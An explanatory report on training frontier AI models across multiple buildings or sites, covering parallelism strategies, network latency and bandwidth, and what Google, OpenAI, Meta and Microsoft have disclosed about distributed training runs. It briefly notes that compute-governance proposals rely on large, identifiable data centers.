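# Training frontier AI models across several data centers, and what it means for site size and monitoring

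## What is multi-site training, and why has training stayed in one place?

Multi-site training means training one AI model, in a single run, on computer chips at two or more sites, where a site is one location with its own power supply. For most of the history of large language models, developers have put all the chips for a run in one data center and joined them with very fast cables. They did this because the chips exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds during training, and distance makes that exchange slower and more expensive. But the largest runs now need more power than many locations can supply, and some developers have begun to spread a run over several buildings or sites.

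### One training step

A language model consists of parameters, numbers that determine how it turns a text into a prediction of the next word. Meta's Llama 3 405B has about 405 billion of them. Training starts from random values and improves them in small steps. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to large-scale training from the software company Hugging Face, divides each step into a forward pass, a backward pass and an update.

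The software first draws a batch of training text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Recent models typically use 4 to 60 million tokens per batch. In the forward pass, the chips run this text through the model's layers to predict each next token. The backward pass starts from the errors in those predictions and works back to the first layer, computing in which direction, and how strongly, changing each parameter would reduce the error. These numbers, one per parameter, make up the gradient. If the batch was split among groups of chips, the groups then average their gradients. The optimizer, the part of the program that applies the gradient, changes every parameter slightly, and the next step uses the updated model. According to the *Playbook*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained on 14 trillion tokens in batches of about 60 million. That works out to about 230,000 steps, each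 with its own exchange of gradients.

In synchronous training, the usual kind, every chip waits for the combined gradient before starting the next batch, so one slow link can hold up the whole run.

A single chip cannot train a frontier model because the model does not fit in its memory. Parameters, gradients and the optimizer's records take up about 16 bytes per parameter, or 6,480 gigabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. An H100, a common Nvidia training chip (GPU), has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 81 of them just to hold this data. Finishing in a reasonable time takes far more. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3 405B, according to *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the public internet. The chips must exchange gradients, and the size of the gradient is the number of parameters times the bytes per value (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, *The Life of a Token*, 2026).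 At two bytes per value, the gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model is 810 gigabytes, or about 6.5 trillion bits.

### Dividing the work among chips

Engineers divide a run in several ways at once, and the ways differ greatly in how often the chips have to communicate.

Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and its own share of the batch. The groups work independently until they combine gradients. The version Meta uses also divides the stored parameters among the groups, so traffic crosses the longest links in two rounds per step, one to collect parameters and one to combine gradients. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard, adds that much of this traffic can run in the background, because the chips can send the gradients of the last layers while they are still computing those of earlier layers.

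Pipeline parallelism divides the model's layers among groups of chips. The first group holds the first stretch of layers, the second group holds the next, and so on, with each group passing its intermediate results to its neighbor. To keep all groups busy, the software splits the batch into micro-batches and feeds them in one after another. Data crosses each boundary between groups twice for every micro-batch, once forward and once backward, and more often if a group holds several separate stretches of the model. Chips sit idle during any delay that the schedule cannot overlap with other work.

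Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer, so every chip computes a fragment of the result. The chips must exchange these fragments at every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, which requires much faster links than the other methods need. *CrossPipe* (Chen, Kubicek and colleagues, 2025) rules out tensor parallelism between distant data centers and says developers normally confine it to chips joined by special high-speed connections such as Nvidia's NVLink. Meta uses tensor parallelism only within a single zone (a section of a data center building), pipeline parallelism between zones, and data parallelism between buildings.

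Researchers disagree about whether data or pipeline parallelism should run over the longest link. Chen and colleagues favor the pipeline because it sends less data. Data-parallel traffic grows with the number of parameters, *N*, while they estimate pipeline traffic as *s* × *d* × *n*, where *s* is the length of a text sequence in tokens, *d* is how many numbers represent each token between layers, and *n* is the number of copies of the model. For Llama 3 405B (*s* = 8,192, *d* = 16,384, *n* = 128), the product is about 17 billion, and *N* is about 24 times larger. But the formula omits the number of micro-batches in a step, and Li and colleagues found that this number largely determines which method is better, because pipeline traffic grows with every micro-batch while data-parallel traffic stays the same. Their results from a test cluster and simulations suggest using data parallelism for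 ordinary "dense" models with many micro-batches, and the pipeline for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative sub-networks and activate only a few for each token. Adding sub-networks enlarges the gradient that data parallelism sends but not the intermediate results that the pipeline sends.

That result also qualifies a common rule of thumb, which is to use data parallelism where delay is the obstacle and pipeline or tensor parallelism where capacity is scarce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) takes this rule from an earlier analysis by Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. However, a pipeline with enough micro-batches can need more capacity than data parallelism does.

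### Latency, bandwidth and oversubscription

Latency is the delay before the first bit of a message arrives, and bandwidth is the number of bits the link carries per second. Chen and colleagues model the time for a message as the latency, plus the message's size divided by the bandwidth.

The distance between sites sets a minimum latency, because light travels through glass fiber at only about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a 2025 feasibility study from a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the delay at 5 microseconds per kilometer. A signal therefore needs 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 km, and a round trip takes at least 10. This delay hardly matters for data parallelism, since a step lasts seconds, but it would slow tensor parallelism badly. In a model of 100 layers, one exchange per layer in each forward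 and backward pass would add 200 crossings, or a full second, to every micro-batch.

A developer can, by contrast, buy more bandwidth by activating unused fibers or laying new ones. Sending the 6.5 trillion bits of the gradient above would take about eleven minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second business internet connection. Epoch AI assumes that each pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 gigabits per second, enough to send the same bits in about an eighth of a second.

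Even so, developers seldom install enough capacity for every chip to send data to another building at full speed. Engineers express the shortfall as an oversubscription ratio. At 1:8, the chips could send eight times as much data as the link can carry. Li and colleagues report ratios of 1:2 to 1:4 between zones, and 1:3 or worse between buildings.

### Four meanings of "multiple data centers"

"Multi-site training" can refer to training across two neighboring data halls or across thousands of home computers, and the industry's terms do little to distinguish these cases. Network engineers use "scale-up" for links among closely coupled chips, "scale-out" for links across racks, and "scale-across" for links between buildings or sites. Kannan Raj, an architect at Oracle, told a conference that scale-across can cover distances from 10 km to thousands of kilometers, the trade publication RCR Wireless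 reported in March 2026.

The table distinguishes four cases. The campus figures and the regional delay and port speed come from Chen and colleagues, and are based on the best equipment on sale in 2025. The regional distances and the oversubscription ratios come from Li and colleagues. The upload speed comes from Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*. The delay for distant sites follows from the speed of light in fiber.

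| Case | Distance | One-way delay | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings on one campus | up to about 2 km | up to 10 microseconds | 800 gigabits per second per port |
| Campuses in one region | tens of km, up to about 100 | 10–200 microseconds at up to 40 km | 200 gigabits per second per port; oversubscription about 1:3 to 1:8 |
| Sites in different regions | hundreds of km or more | 1 millisecond per 200 km | depends on the fiber; oversubscription beyond 1:8 |
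| Volunteers' machines on the internet | any | often tens of milliseconds | about 60 megabits per second upload from a home |

A run on one campus is multi-building rather than multi-site, even if the developer says it uses several data centers. Chen and colleagues call the communication overhead within a campus negligible. Between campuses in one region, the delay stays well under a millisecond, and the scarce resource is network capacity. Sites in different regions need long-haul fiber. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputing, likens a run over several clusters to one tightly coupled job across Frontier, Aurora and Perlmutter, supercomputers at three separate American national laboratories. A volunteer's home connection, at 60 megabits per second, would take 30 hours to upload one gradient of the size above, so volunteer projects depend on methods that communicate far less.

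In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) classify training runs by how many sites house the chips and how many parties contribute them. They call a run centralized if one party uses one site, as with xAI's Grok 3, and distributed if one party uses many sites, as with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. A run is decentralized if many parties contribute chips at many sites. Their example is INTELLECT-1, which the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on contributed chips. They found no example of many parties contributing chips at a single site.

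The scheme is useful mainly because it separates volunteers from large companies, which have different motives and resources. It does not account for distance, so two campuses 40 km apart and two sites 4,000 km apart fall into the same quadrant, though the engineering differs a great deal. The labels are also far from standard. Epoch AI's study uses "decentralized" for a single company with many sites, which Kryś and colleagues would call distributed. They define decentralized training as having no central body that coordinates the run, and concede that no training protocol had fully met this condition by 2025.

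### Why developers prefer one location

The size of a site is usually given in watts of electrical power, because power limits how many chips the site can run. A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the supply of about 80,000 households, so a gigawatt would serve about 800,000. Only the very largest industrial plants draw that much power; Epoch AI names aluminum smelters in Saudi Arabia (1.2 gigawatts) and Bahrain (1.6 gigawatts). One gigawatt can run roughly 370,000 chips in the Nvidia server racks that Epoch AI uses in its estimates, after allowing for cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training*, written with the electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts that the largest single training runs in 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

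Given the choice, a developer would still train at a single site. One reason is that the links within a site are fast. A future training method that needs heavy communication might work only on one campus, while any method that works across sites also works on a campus. Another reason is that using several sites adds possible failures and makes recovery harder. A large cluster has millions of components, and some are always breaking. When a failure interrupts a run, the developer restarts it from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state, and loses the work done since. Every long-haul link is one more thing that can fail, and Li and colleagues observed packet loss between Meta's regions at more than 20 times the rate inside a building. Saving and restoring checkpoints is also more complicated when the chips are spread across sites.

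Several sites are also harder to build and maintain than one campus, which needs only one set of permits and one maintenance staff. The developer has to deal with several permitting regimes, find skilled workers and materials at each site, and get separate permits for fiber that crosses state lines. Epoch AI lists most of these drawbacks in a study where its main argument is that splitting a run is easier than most people think, which makes the list more credible.

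The case for training across several sites rests mostly on power. Epoch AI concludes that even the largest runs could be split this way without wasting much of the chips' time, but the 10-gigawatt network it describes is hypothetical. A developer that can get enough power on one campus has little reason to take on the extra difficulty of splitting a run, and Epoch AI expects companies to do so only when they have no other option.

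Many proposals for overseeing AI rely on giant data centers being hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that most of the monitoring and enforcement mechanisms it reviews are based on the assumption that training happens in centralized, identifiable data centers, which it calls "increasingly fragile". *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the possibility that a developer might arrange its hardware specifically to escape registration. Neither concern applies much to a second building on the same campus, but both grow as sites become smaller and more numerous.

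## Which developers have trained across sites, and how far apart?

Google, OpenAI and Meta have each said that they trained a named model on chips in more than one building or cluster. Only Google has mentioned using more than one site, and none of the three has described a run across hundreds of kilometers. Microsoft has built a network between Wisconsin and Atlanta for runs over that kind of distance, but nobody is publicly known to have trained a named model across both locations yet.

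Google refers to data centers, OpenAI to clusters and Meta to buildings, and any of these could be a few hundred meters apart. Claims about what a network can do should be considered separately from claims about actual training runs, because a company can link two sites and never train a model across them.

### Google

Google made the earliest claim of training across data centers. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, in multiple data centers on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The chips were grouped into SuperPods, each with 4,096 chips according to Lockwood. Google divided the model among the chips within each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods. Training was synchronous, which is the ordinary method, and according to the technical report, Google's network had enough bandwidth and low enough latency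 to support it across data centers.

The report gives no distances. Lockwood also quotes Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, who said that Google trained Gemini across multiple sites and multiple clusters within those sites. No other frontier developer has claimed multi-site training so directly. Kurian did not define "site", so the sites could be next to each other.

The main source on Gemini 2.5, a model from 2025, is *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). Google again used synchronous data parallelism, this time over several pods of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers, so at least 17,920 chips in total. The paper reports a goodput of 93%, compared with 97% for the first Gemini at a smaller scale. Goodput is the share of a run's elapsed time spent on new training steps rather than on restarting after failures and repeating lost work. A step that takes longer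 because the data centers are far apart still counts as useful time, so the 93% doesn't indicate how far apart they were.

The best clue to the distance between Google's sites is *Multi-Datacenter Training*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024). It maps Google's largest AI campuses, which fall into two groups. Around the Iowa–Nebraska border, three sites lie about 15 miles (24 km) from each other and a fourth, in Lincoln, is about 50 miles (80 km) away. The other group consists of three campuses around Columbus, Ohio. The report says MegaScaler, Google's software for dividing up a run, could spread synchronous training over several campuses in one region, meaning an area less than 100 km across. If the report is right and Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way, the data centers it used were at most some tens of kilometers apart and may have been next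 to each other. Google has not confirmed this.

In April 2026 Google announced a new network, Virgo. *Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) presents it as a response to models that have outgrown general-purpose data center networks. Google Cloud says Virgo can connect 134,000 of the company's newest training chips within a single data center, and more than one million across multiple sites in one training cluster. Google did not name a multi-site cluster of that size, the distance between its sites, or a model trained on it. In November 2026 *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, in Tom's Hardware, described Virgo as a way to treat a whole campus as one system, which would mean that much of its use is across several buildings. The same article called scale-across networks "(almost) here" and warned that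 a fast link between two large clusters does not make them behave like one.

### OpenAI

OpenAI had to use what its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, called multicluster training for GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. In a conversation the company published about how it trained the model, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, he explained that the computing power it needed "was not available as part of one cluster." He listed multicluster training among the reasons OpenAI could not reuse the software it had built for GPT-4.

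A cluster is a set of chips on one network, and a large campus can hold several. GPT-4.5 clearly outgrew one cluster, but whether it was trained at more than one site is unknown. Kryś and colleagues count it as a run over many sites, but Tootoonchian did not say that. A paper on power stabilization that Lockwood attributes to OpenAI also hints at multi-site training. It describes large synchronous jobs whose machines fill most of a data center, "or even multiple datacenters in the same grid." That sounds like neighboring facilities, but they could be far apart, since a single interconnected grid covers most of the eastern United States, including both Wisconsin and Georgia.

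### Meta

Meta has published far more than its competitors about where its chips are. In late 2023 it built two clusters of 24,000 H100s, each designed to use all the power of one data center building (Meta, 2025). It trained Llama 3 within a single building. The next cluster had to be several times larger than any one building could power, so Meta emptied five neighboring data centers that were in use for other work and turned them into a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. According to the trade publication Converge Digest, Meta dug new fiber trenches, quadrupled the network's capacity and designed robots to move the racks.

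Llama 4, from 2025, is the first model that Meta is known to have trained across buildings. Li and colleagues report that its pretraining (the long first phase, in which a model learns from a huge body of text) used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings. They do not name the cluster, but the one with 129,000 chips is the obvious candidate. They also put the delay between buildings at the short end of a range that starts at 50 microseconds. Light travels 10 km through fiber in that time, and switches cause part of the delay, so the buildings were probably less than 10 km apart. The run is well documented by engineers who worked on the system, and everything they report fits training in one location.

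Meta has since repeated the pattern with newer chips. *Meta's GB200 cluster* (Lockwood, 2026) describes a cluster of 83,000 Nvidia GB200s in five buildings of 30 megawatts each.

The largest example is Prometheus, Meta's cluster in New Albany, Ohio. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), an October post by Meta's engineers, reports that the company has completed the first phase and used it to train Muse Wonder, its new frontier model. The cluster now has hundreds of thousands of GPUs in interconnected buildings, and Meta plans to reach about a million, "all functioning in lockstep." Some of the buildings are conventional data centers, and others are weatherproof tents, which Meta put up because one of its usual groups of buildings could supply only a small fraction of a gigawatt. Part of the cluster is in neighboring data centers that belong to other companies.

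Epoch AI, which has followed the construction from outside, estimated that the finished buildings could supply 368 megawatts to computing equipment in the spring of 2026. It also concluded from infrared drone video that four more tents were operating by the end of August. This is independent evidence that the buildings exist and run, but the evidence about the training comes from Meta. That evidence is less exact than for Llama 4, because Lee and colleagues credit the first phase as a whole with training the Muse models, which leaves it unclear whether a single run used all of it.

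Meta has also built the equipment for longer links. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes backend aggregation, a layer of large switches that connects the networks of individual buildings to each other and to other regions. It can carry 16 to 48 petabits (thousand trillion bits) per second between two regions. Even at the lower figure, the 6.5-trillion-bit gradient of a model the size of Llama 3 405B would pass through in less than half a millisecond. But Meta uses "region" to mean a group of buildings in one location, and the post gives no distances between regions, so two regions could be close together or in different states. In 2025 Meta wrote that it was adapting its software for long-distance training across data centers. In May 2026, Li and colleagues still presented expansion to regions more than 200 km apart as the next stage.

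### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has made the boldest claim about distance. In November 2025 it announced that a new data center in Atlanta, the second of a design it calls Fairwater, would work with the first, in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, puts the distance at roughly 700 miles (1,100 km). A signal would take about 11 milliseconds to make the round trip over a perfectly straight fiber. A dedicated network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connects the two sites to each other and to Microsoft's older AI supercomputers.

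Two posts from Microsoft describe this network's purpose, with different emphases. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a feature article for general readers, the manager Alistair Speirs describes the system as "running one complex job across millions of pieces of hardware," with a network of sites supporting that one job. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, describes synchronous training in the same article. The article gives the impression that Microsoft intends to train this way between Wisconsin and Georgia.

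Microsoft's *Infinite scale*, the engineering post that accompanied the announcement, presents the network as an answer to training jobs that outgrow one facility. But when it explains how the sites will work together, it describes "dynamic allocation of diverse AI workloads" and keeping the combined system's GPUs busy. It lists pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (in which a model attempts a task and learns from the scores) and producing synthetic training data as separate workloads with different needs.

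If Wisconsin does the pre-training and Atlanta the fine-tuning, the sites have to pass the model between them only once, and an ordinary link would do. If both sites pre-train the same model synchronously, they exchange gradients at every step, for weeks. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because one site can generate attempts while another updates the model and occasionally sends out new copies. A company could describe any of these as several sites working on one job, but only synchronous pre-training across sites is certainly multi-site training in the strict sense. Data Center Frontier expects pre-training to stay at one site while other phases move around. But the publication notes that it wrote the article partly with an AI tool, and the article cites nobody at Microsoft on this point, so it is weak evidence of what the company does.

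Atlanta began operating in October 2025, but Microsoft did not finish its first data center in Mount Pleasant until June 2026, WisBusiness reported in *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). Only one of the two sites was therefore complete when Microsoft announced the pair. Russinovich more or less acknowledged that long-distance training was still to come, saying that "nobody's really run into that problem yet" because no one else had reached Microsoft's scale. Both sites were operating by the second half of 2026, so a joint run has been physically possible since then. Neither of Microsoft's posts names a model trained across the two sites, and none has come to public attention since.

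There may also have been little need for one. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Epoch AI's Lee (2025) calculated that Fairwater Atlanta alone could perform 23 such runs a month. Lee expected the Wisconsin site to be capable of more than 225 a month by the end of 2027.

### Anthropic, xAI, Amazon and the Chinese developers

There is little public information about the remaining large developers. In 2024, Patel and colleagues named Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as companies already carrying out plans to train across several campuses. Anthropic does not appear to have confirmed this or linked any of its Claude models to such a run. It rents chips from other companies. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, from 2026, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) sells $26 billion of GPU capacity a year to Anthropic and Google. A customer with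 several suppliers probably has chips in several places, but it can use them for separate jobs rather than one training run.

SpaceXAI has concentrated its chips. Its Colossus 2 system had 550,000 chips by November 2026 (110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300), according to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, a German report on a round of training benchmarks. The company has made no known claim of training a model across distant sites.

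Neither Amazon nor any large Chinese developer appears to have named a frontier model trained across sites. SemiAnalysis suggests in passing a reason for the Chinese companies, that they have too little computing power to reach the frontier. A developer that cannot fill one large campus does not need a second unless power constraints or export controls force it to spread its chips across sites.

Smaller firms have also begun to build such links. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a webinar invitation from the storage company WEKA, advertises a link that the cloud provider WhiteFiber built with WEKA and the network company DriveNets. According to the vendors, it carries 136 terabits per second over 83 km of fiber with a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, close to the minimum for light in fiber.

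### The claims side by side

In the table, "named run" means the developer has said it trained a particular model in more than one building, cluster or site. "Built" means the network exists but nobody has named a model trained over its full length. "Plan" covers anything a company has only said it can or will do.

| Model or network | Date | Distance | Who says so | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
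| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | undisclosed | *Gemini*; Google's Kurian, quoted by Lockwood | named run, multi-site by Kurian's account |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | undisclosed, perhaps tens of km at most | *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*; the distance is an inference from Patel and colleagues | named run, several data centers |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | undisclosed | OpenAI's Tootoonchian, quoted by Lockwood | named run, several clusters |
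| Llama 4 | 2025 | probably under 10 km | Li and colleagues | named run, multi-building |
| Muse Wonder on Prometheus | 2026 | buildings in and around New Albany | Lee and colleagues | named run, probably multi-building |
| Microsoft's AI WAN between Fairwater sites | announced 2025, both sites open since June 2026 | about 1,100 km | Microsoft; distance from Data Center Frontier | built |
| WhiteFiber's link | 2026 | 83 km | WEKA | built, on the vendors' word |
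| Meta's links between regions | 2026 | undisclosed | Meta | built at least in part |
| Virgo across sites | 2026 | undisclosed | Google Cloud | plan |

Every named training run in the table either took place in one area or has no published distance between sites. The only stated distance above 100 km is for a network with no named run.

### Fiber miles and route miles

Companies are also spending heavily on long-haul fiber, and observers sometimes take the mileage as a sign that multi-site training is under way. The mileage is easy to misread because the industry counts it in two ways. Route miles measure the length of a cable's path, and fiber miles measure the total length of the glass strands inside it. One mile of cable with 100 strands is therefore one route mile and 100 fiber miles.

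Microsoft's widely repeated figure of 120,000 miles for the AI WAN is in fiber miles, which count each strand in a cable separately. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that the network operator Zayo has 32 million fiber miles on 224,000 route miles in North America, an average of about 143 strands along each route. At that density, Microsoft's 120,000 fiber miles would fit along about 840 miles of cable, slightly more than the distance from Mount Pleasant to Atlanta. Microsoft probably has fewer strands on many more routes, since the network also reaches other sites.

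It is also unclear how much of this fiber is new. Microsoft's engineering post says the company delivered over 120,000 "new fiber miles" in a year. According to the feature article, Microsoft laid some of the cables for the network and repurposed others it had acquired years earlier. Both can be true if "new" means new to this network.

The Zayo figures come from a report on a deal with Nvidia in August 2026. Zayo plans to build more than 8,000 miles of cable, with six new long-distance routes and extra capacity in ten busy markets. That figure appears to be in route miles rather than fiber miles. It is fifteen times smaller than Microsoft's figure, but if Zayo installs its average number of strands, the project would come to more than a million fiber miles, over nine times Microsoft's total. Nvidia, as a customer, will have access to a significant part of the capacity but no share in the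 network. Zayo will own and operate the cables and sell the remaining capacity to others.

Mileage in either unit is a poor guide to how much data the operator can send. Patel and colleagues explain that digging the trench is most of the cost of a land cable, so companies often lay hundreds or thousands of fiber pairs at once and leave many unused. To use a pair, the operator needs lasers and other equipment at both ends and amplifiers every 60 to 100 km, and it often starts with only a few of the available wavelengths. Lockwood quotes the Microsoft executive Scott Guthrie as saying in May 2025 that the AI WAN's bandwidth was up to 400 terabits per second. Eight fiber pairs could carry all of that at 51 terabits per second each, the rate Epoch AI assumes in its study of decentralized training.

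Traffic between sites may not be for training. Developers also need long-haul fiber for inference (running finished models for users) and for copying training data and checkpoints between sites. Microsoft plans to use its Fairwater sites for inference as well as training, and its AI WAN will connect exabytes (billions of gigabytes) of storage. Zayo bought another company's city fiber networks partly to serve inference. A dedicated link between two AI campuses is a reasonable sign that the owner wants the option of training across them, but it would look the same from outside if the owner used it only to move files and answer queries.

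### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Much of the expectation that training would soon span the country comes from a September 2024 SemiAnalysis report. Patel and colleagues argued that synchronous training at a single site was reaching its limits. They predicted Google would be able to run gigawatt-scale training across campuses in 2025, and Microsoft and OpenAI would connect very large campuses and train across the country. They also believed the industry was returning to asynchronous training, in which groups of chips do not wait for each other at every step.

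The analysts' forecast of construction has held up well. Microsoft has connected distant campuses with a dedicated network, and Google now advertises clusters that span sites. The analysts assumed bandwidth of about 5 petabits per second between campuses in a region and 1 petabit per second between regions. Meta's 16 to 48 petabits per second is well above both. They did not list Meta among the companies already moving to several campuses, but Meta has since published the most detailed account of training across buildings.

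There is less evidence for the forecast of how developers would use these networks. Two years later, there is no public example of Microsoft, OpenAI or anyone else training a named frontier model across the country. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it may seem, because a company could have made such a run without announcing it and, according to the same report, leading developers had almost stopped publishing their methods for keeping large runs going.

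There is no public sign of the shift to asynchronous training either. Gemini 2.5 was trained synchronously, Meta plans to train synchronously on a million chips, and Russinovich assumes in his explanation of Fairwater that all GPUs update the model at the same time. Meta's choice is deliberate. Li and colleagues consider only methods that leave the mathematics of training unchanged, so that the researchers who develop and debug the models do not have to deal with side effects of the network.

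## How is a run kept in step across distance, and what does it cost?

Synchronous training can go no faster than its slowest exchange of gradients. Distance lengthens that exchange, but propagation delay is usually a small part of the slowdown. The slowdown depends more on the link's bandwidth, how much of the exchange can happen while the chips are still computing, and how often the link loses data.

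Nvidia reported in 2025 that a run split between two sites about 1,000 km apart kept 96% of its single-site speed, but the run used only 3,072 chips. The evidence at the scale of 100,000 chips comes from Meta and covers only buildings that are close together.

### Combining gradients inside each site first

Suppose two sites each hold four copies of a model. If every copy sent its gradient to the other site, the long link would carry four gradients in each direction at every step. Hierarchical all-reduce, which Nvidia added to its training software for runs across data centers, cuts this to one:

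1. Within each site, the copies divide the gradient into quarters, and each copy adds up one quarter from all four.
2. Each copy swaps its quarter with its counterpart at the other site, and both add the two together.
3. Within each site, the copies pass the finished quarters around until all of them hold the whole gradient.

Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if all eight copies had averaged their gradients directly. Only the second step uses the long link, as Nvidia explains in a post on its communication library, so adding copies at a site doesn't increase long-haul traffic. Each site also keeps its own optimizer records and updates its own parameters, so the parameters never have to cross the long link.

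The drawback is higher memory use. Li and colleagues tried a similar scheme on a 17-billion-parameter model with four copies in two groups. The chips representing each group had to hold a complete gradient, which left room for micro-batches only half as large. With moderate oversubscription, the run was slightly slower than under Meta's usual method, which sends parameters as well as gradients between buildings. With 1:16 oversubscription, it was 6.8% faster.

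The second step takes longer with more than two sites. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a ring in which each participant sends only to one neighbor and receives only from the other. A ring of *k* participants needs 2*k* − 2 consecutive transfers, each carrying 1/*k* of the gradient, so two sites need two transfers and twelve sites need 22. The amount of data each site sends grows much less, from the size of one gradient to about 1.8 times that.

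### How long one exchange takes

In symbols, the time for a message to get from one site to another is:

time = *D*/*v* + *M*/*B*

Here *D* is the distance, *v* the speed of light in fiber (about 200,000 km per second), *M* the message size in bits and *B* the bandwidth in bits per second.

When sites exchange a whole gradient, limited bandwidth usually causes much more delay than distance. Internet2, which runs a national network for American research and education, has built a 57.6-terabit-per-second link between two data centers 300 km apart, according to Deaton, one of its vice presidents. A signal would take 1.5 milliseconds to travel that distance, while transmitting the 6.5-trillion-bit gradient of a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 113 milliseconds. Halving the bandwidth would add another 113 milliseconds, while moving the sites ten times as far apart would add less than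 14.

On the same link, a message smaller than about 11 gigabytes takes longer to travel the distance than to send. This matters because chips usually split a gradient into smaller messages.

Whether 113 milliseconds is a long time depends on how long a training step takes. Training takes roughly six FLOP (arithmetic operations on numbers with a fractional part) per parameter per token. If *N* is the number of parameters, *T* the number of tokens in a batch and *C* the useful FLOP per second of all the chips together, the computing in one step takes 6*NT*/*C* seconds. Sending the gradient at 16 bits per value over a link of *B* bits per second takes 16*N*/*B* seconds. Since *N* appears in both, model size cancels out, and sending the gradient takes less time than the computing whenever *B* is greater than about 2.7 × *C*/*T*.

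In a test with 98,000 H100s, Salpekar and colleagues measured about 450 trillion useful FLOP per second on each chip, or 4.4 × 10¹⁹ in total. The bandwidth threshold for such a cluster would be about 2 terabits per second with batches of 60 million tokens, and about 30 terabits per second with batches of 4 million. A real link needs to be well above the threshold, because only part of each step is available for the exchange. The threshold rises if a developer adds chips without enlarging the batch, and it is also higher for mixture-of-experts models. A model with ten times as many parameters as it uses for each token needs ten times the bandwidth of a dense model.

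### Hiding the exchange behind computation

If the chips stop computing during the exchange, it lengthens the step by its full duration. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, 4 seconds of computing followed by 1 second of synchronization wastes 20% of the time. But most of the exchange can run during the backward pass. Only the part for the first layer, which that pass reaches last, has no remaining computation to overlap with.

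Overlapping the exchange with computing cannot hide all of the delay once the exchange takes longer than the computing. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, each step takes 6.2 seconds to compute, but transferring the gradients takes 60 seconds. Even with perfect overlap, the chips would be idle for about 54 seconds of every minute, and training would take about ten times as long. The developer would need a faster link or a method that synchronizes less often, though such a method changes the mathematics of training.

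*Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated data-parallel training of models the size of GPT-3 on up to 8,192 chips at two sites. When the sites were up to 10 km apart, almost all of the data exchange overlapped with computation. At 1,000 km, a run on H100s took about 26 times as long as at 0.3 km. A run on older A100s took only about 4 times as long, because they compute about a third as fast and so leave more time for the exchange. In a smaller configuration, doubling the bandwidth improved the overlap by at most 0.66%.

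This result can be reconciled with Nvidia's loss of 4% over the same distance because the two setups differ. The simulated chips exchange gradients layer by layer, in messages that typically range from 1 to 100 megabytes. Even a 100-megabyte message takes 1 millisecond to send and 5 to travel the simulated link, so most of the time is spent waiting, and the wait repeats for each layer. The simulation also assumes that an H100 computes at its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, more than twice what Meta achieved, which halves the computing time that can overlap with the exchange. The researchers work for Corning, a fiber manufacturer, and their paper makes the case for hollow-core fiber, in which light travels about 50% faster. Their factor of 26 shows how much badly arranged exchanges can slow training, but it is a poor estimate of the slowdown that is unavoidable at 1,000 km.

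Pipelines need a different kind of overlap. In the standard schedule, a group of chips alternates between forward and backward passes, and it cannot start a new forward pass until the next group returns the backward results of an earlier micro-batch. If the next group is at another site, those results arrive late. The resulting idle time spreads to the other groups and recurs as more micro-batches pass through.

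*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) closes these gaps by starting extra micro-batches early, so that the chips have work while they wait. Each extra forward pass hides a delay of about (*F* + *B*)/2, where *F* and *B* are here the durations of one forward and one backward pass. Each extra pass also takes up memory, because the chips must store its intermediate results until the backward pass, which limits how much delay they can hide. The researchers tested the method on 64 Huawei chips in three data center regions, with links of 120 km and models of 13 and 72 billion parameters. At best, it cut the share of time the chips sat idle by 79% and shortened the average step by about 9%.

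### Meta's production runs

Li and colleagues report that just 11.3% of the traffic in Meta's production runs crosses between buildings, because Meta uses only data parallelism between them. The slowest 1% of messages took at least 85 microseconds between buildings, compared with 40 inside one. Meta also turned off the network's standard congestion control, which slows senders when queues build up, because large switch buffers and Meta's own software kept traffic stable without it.

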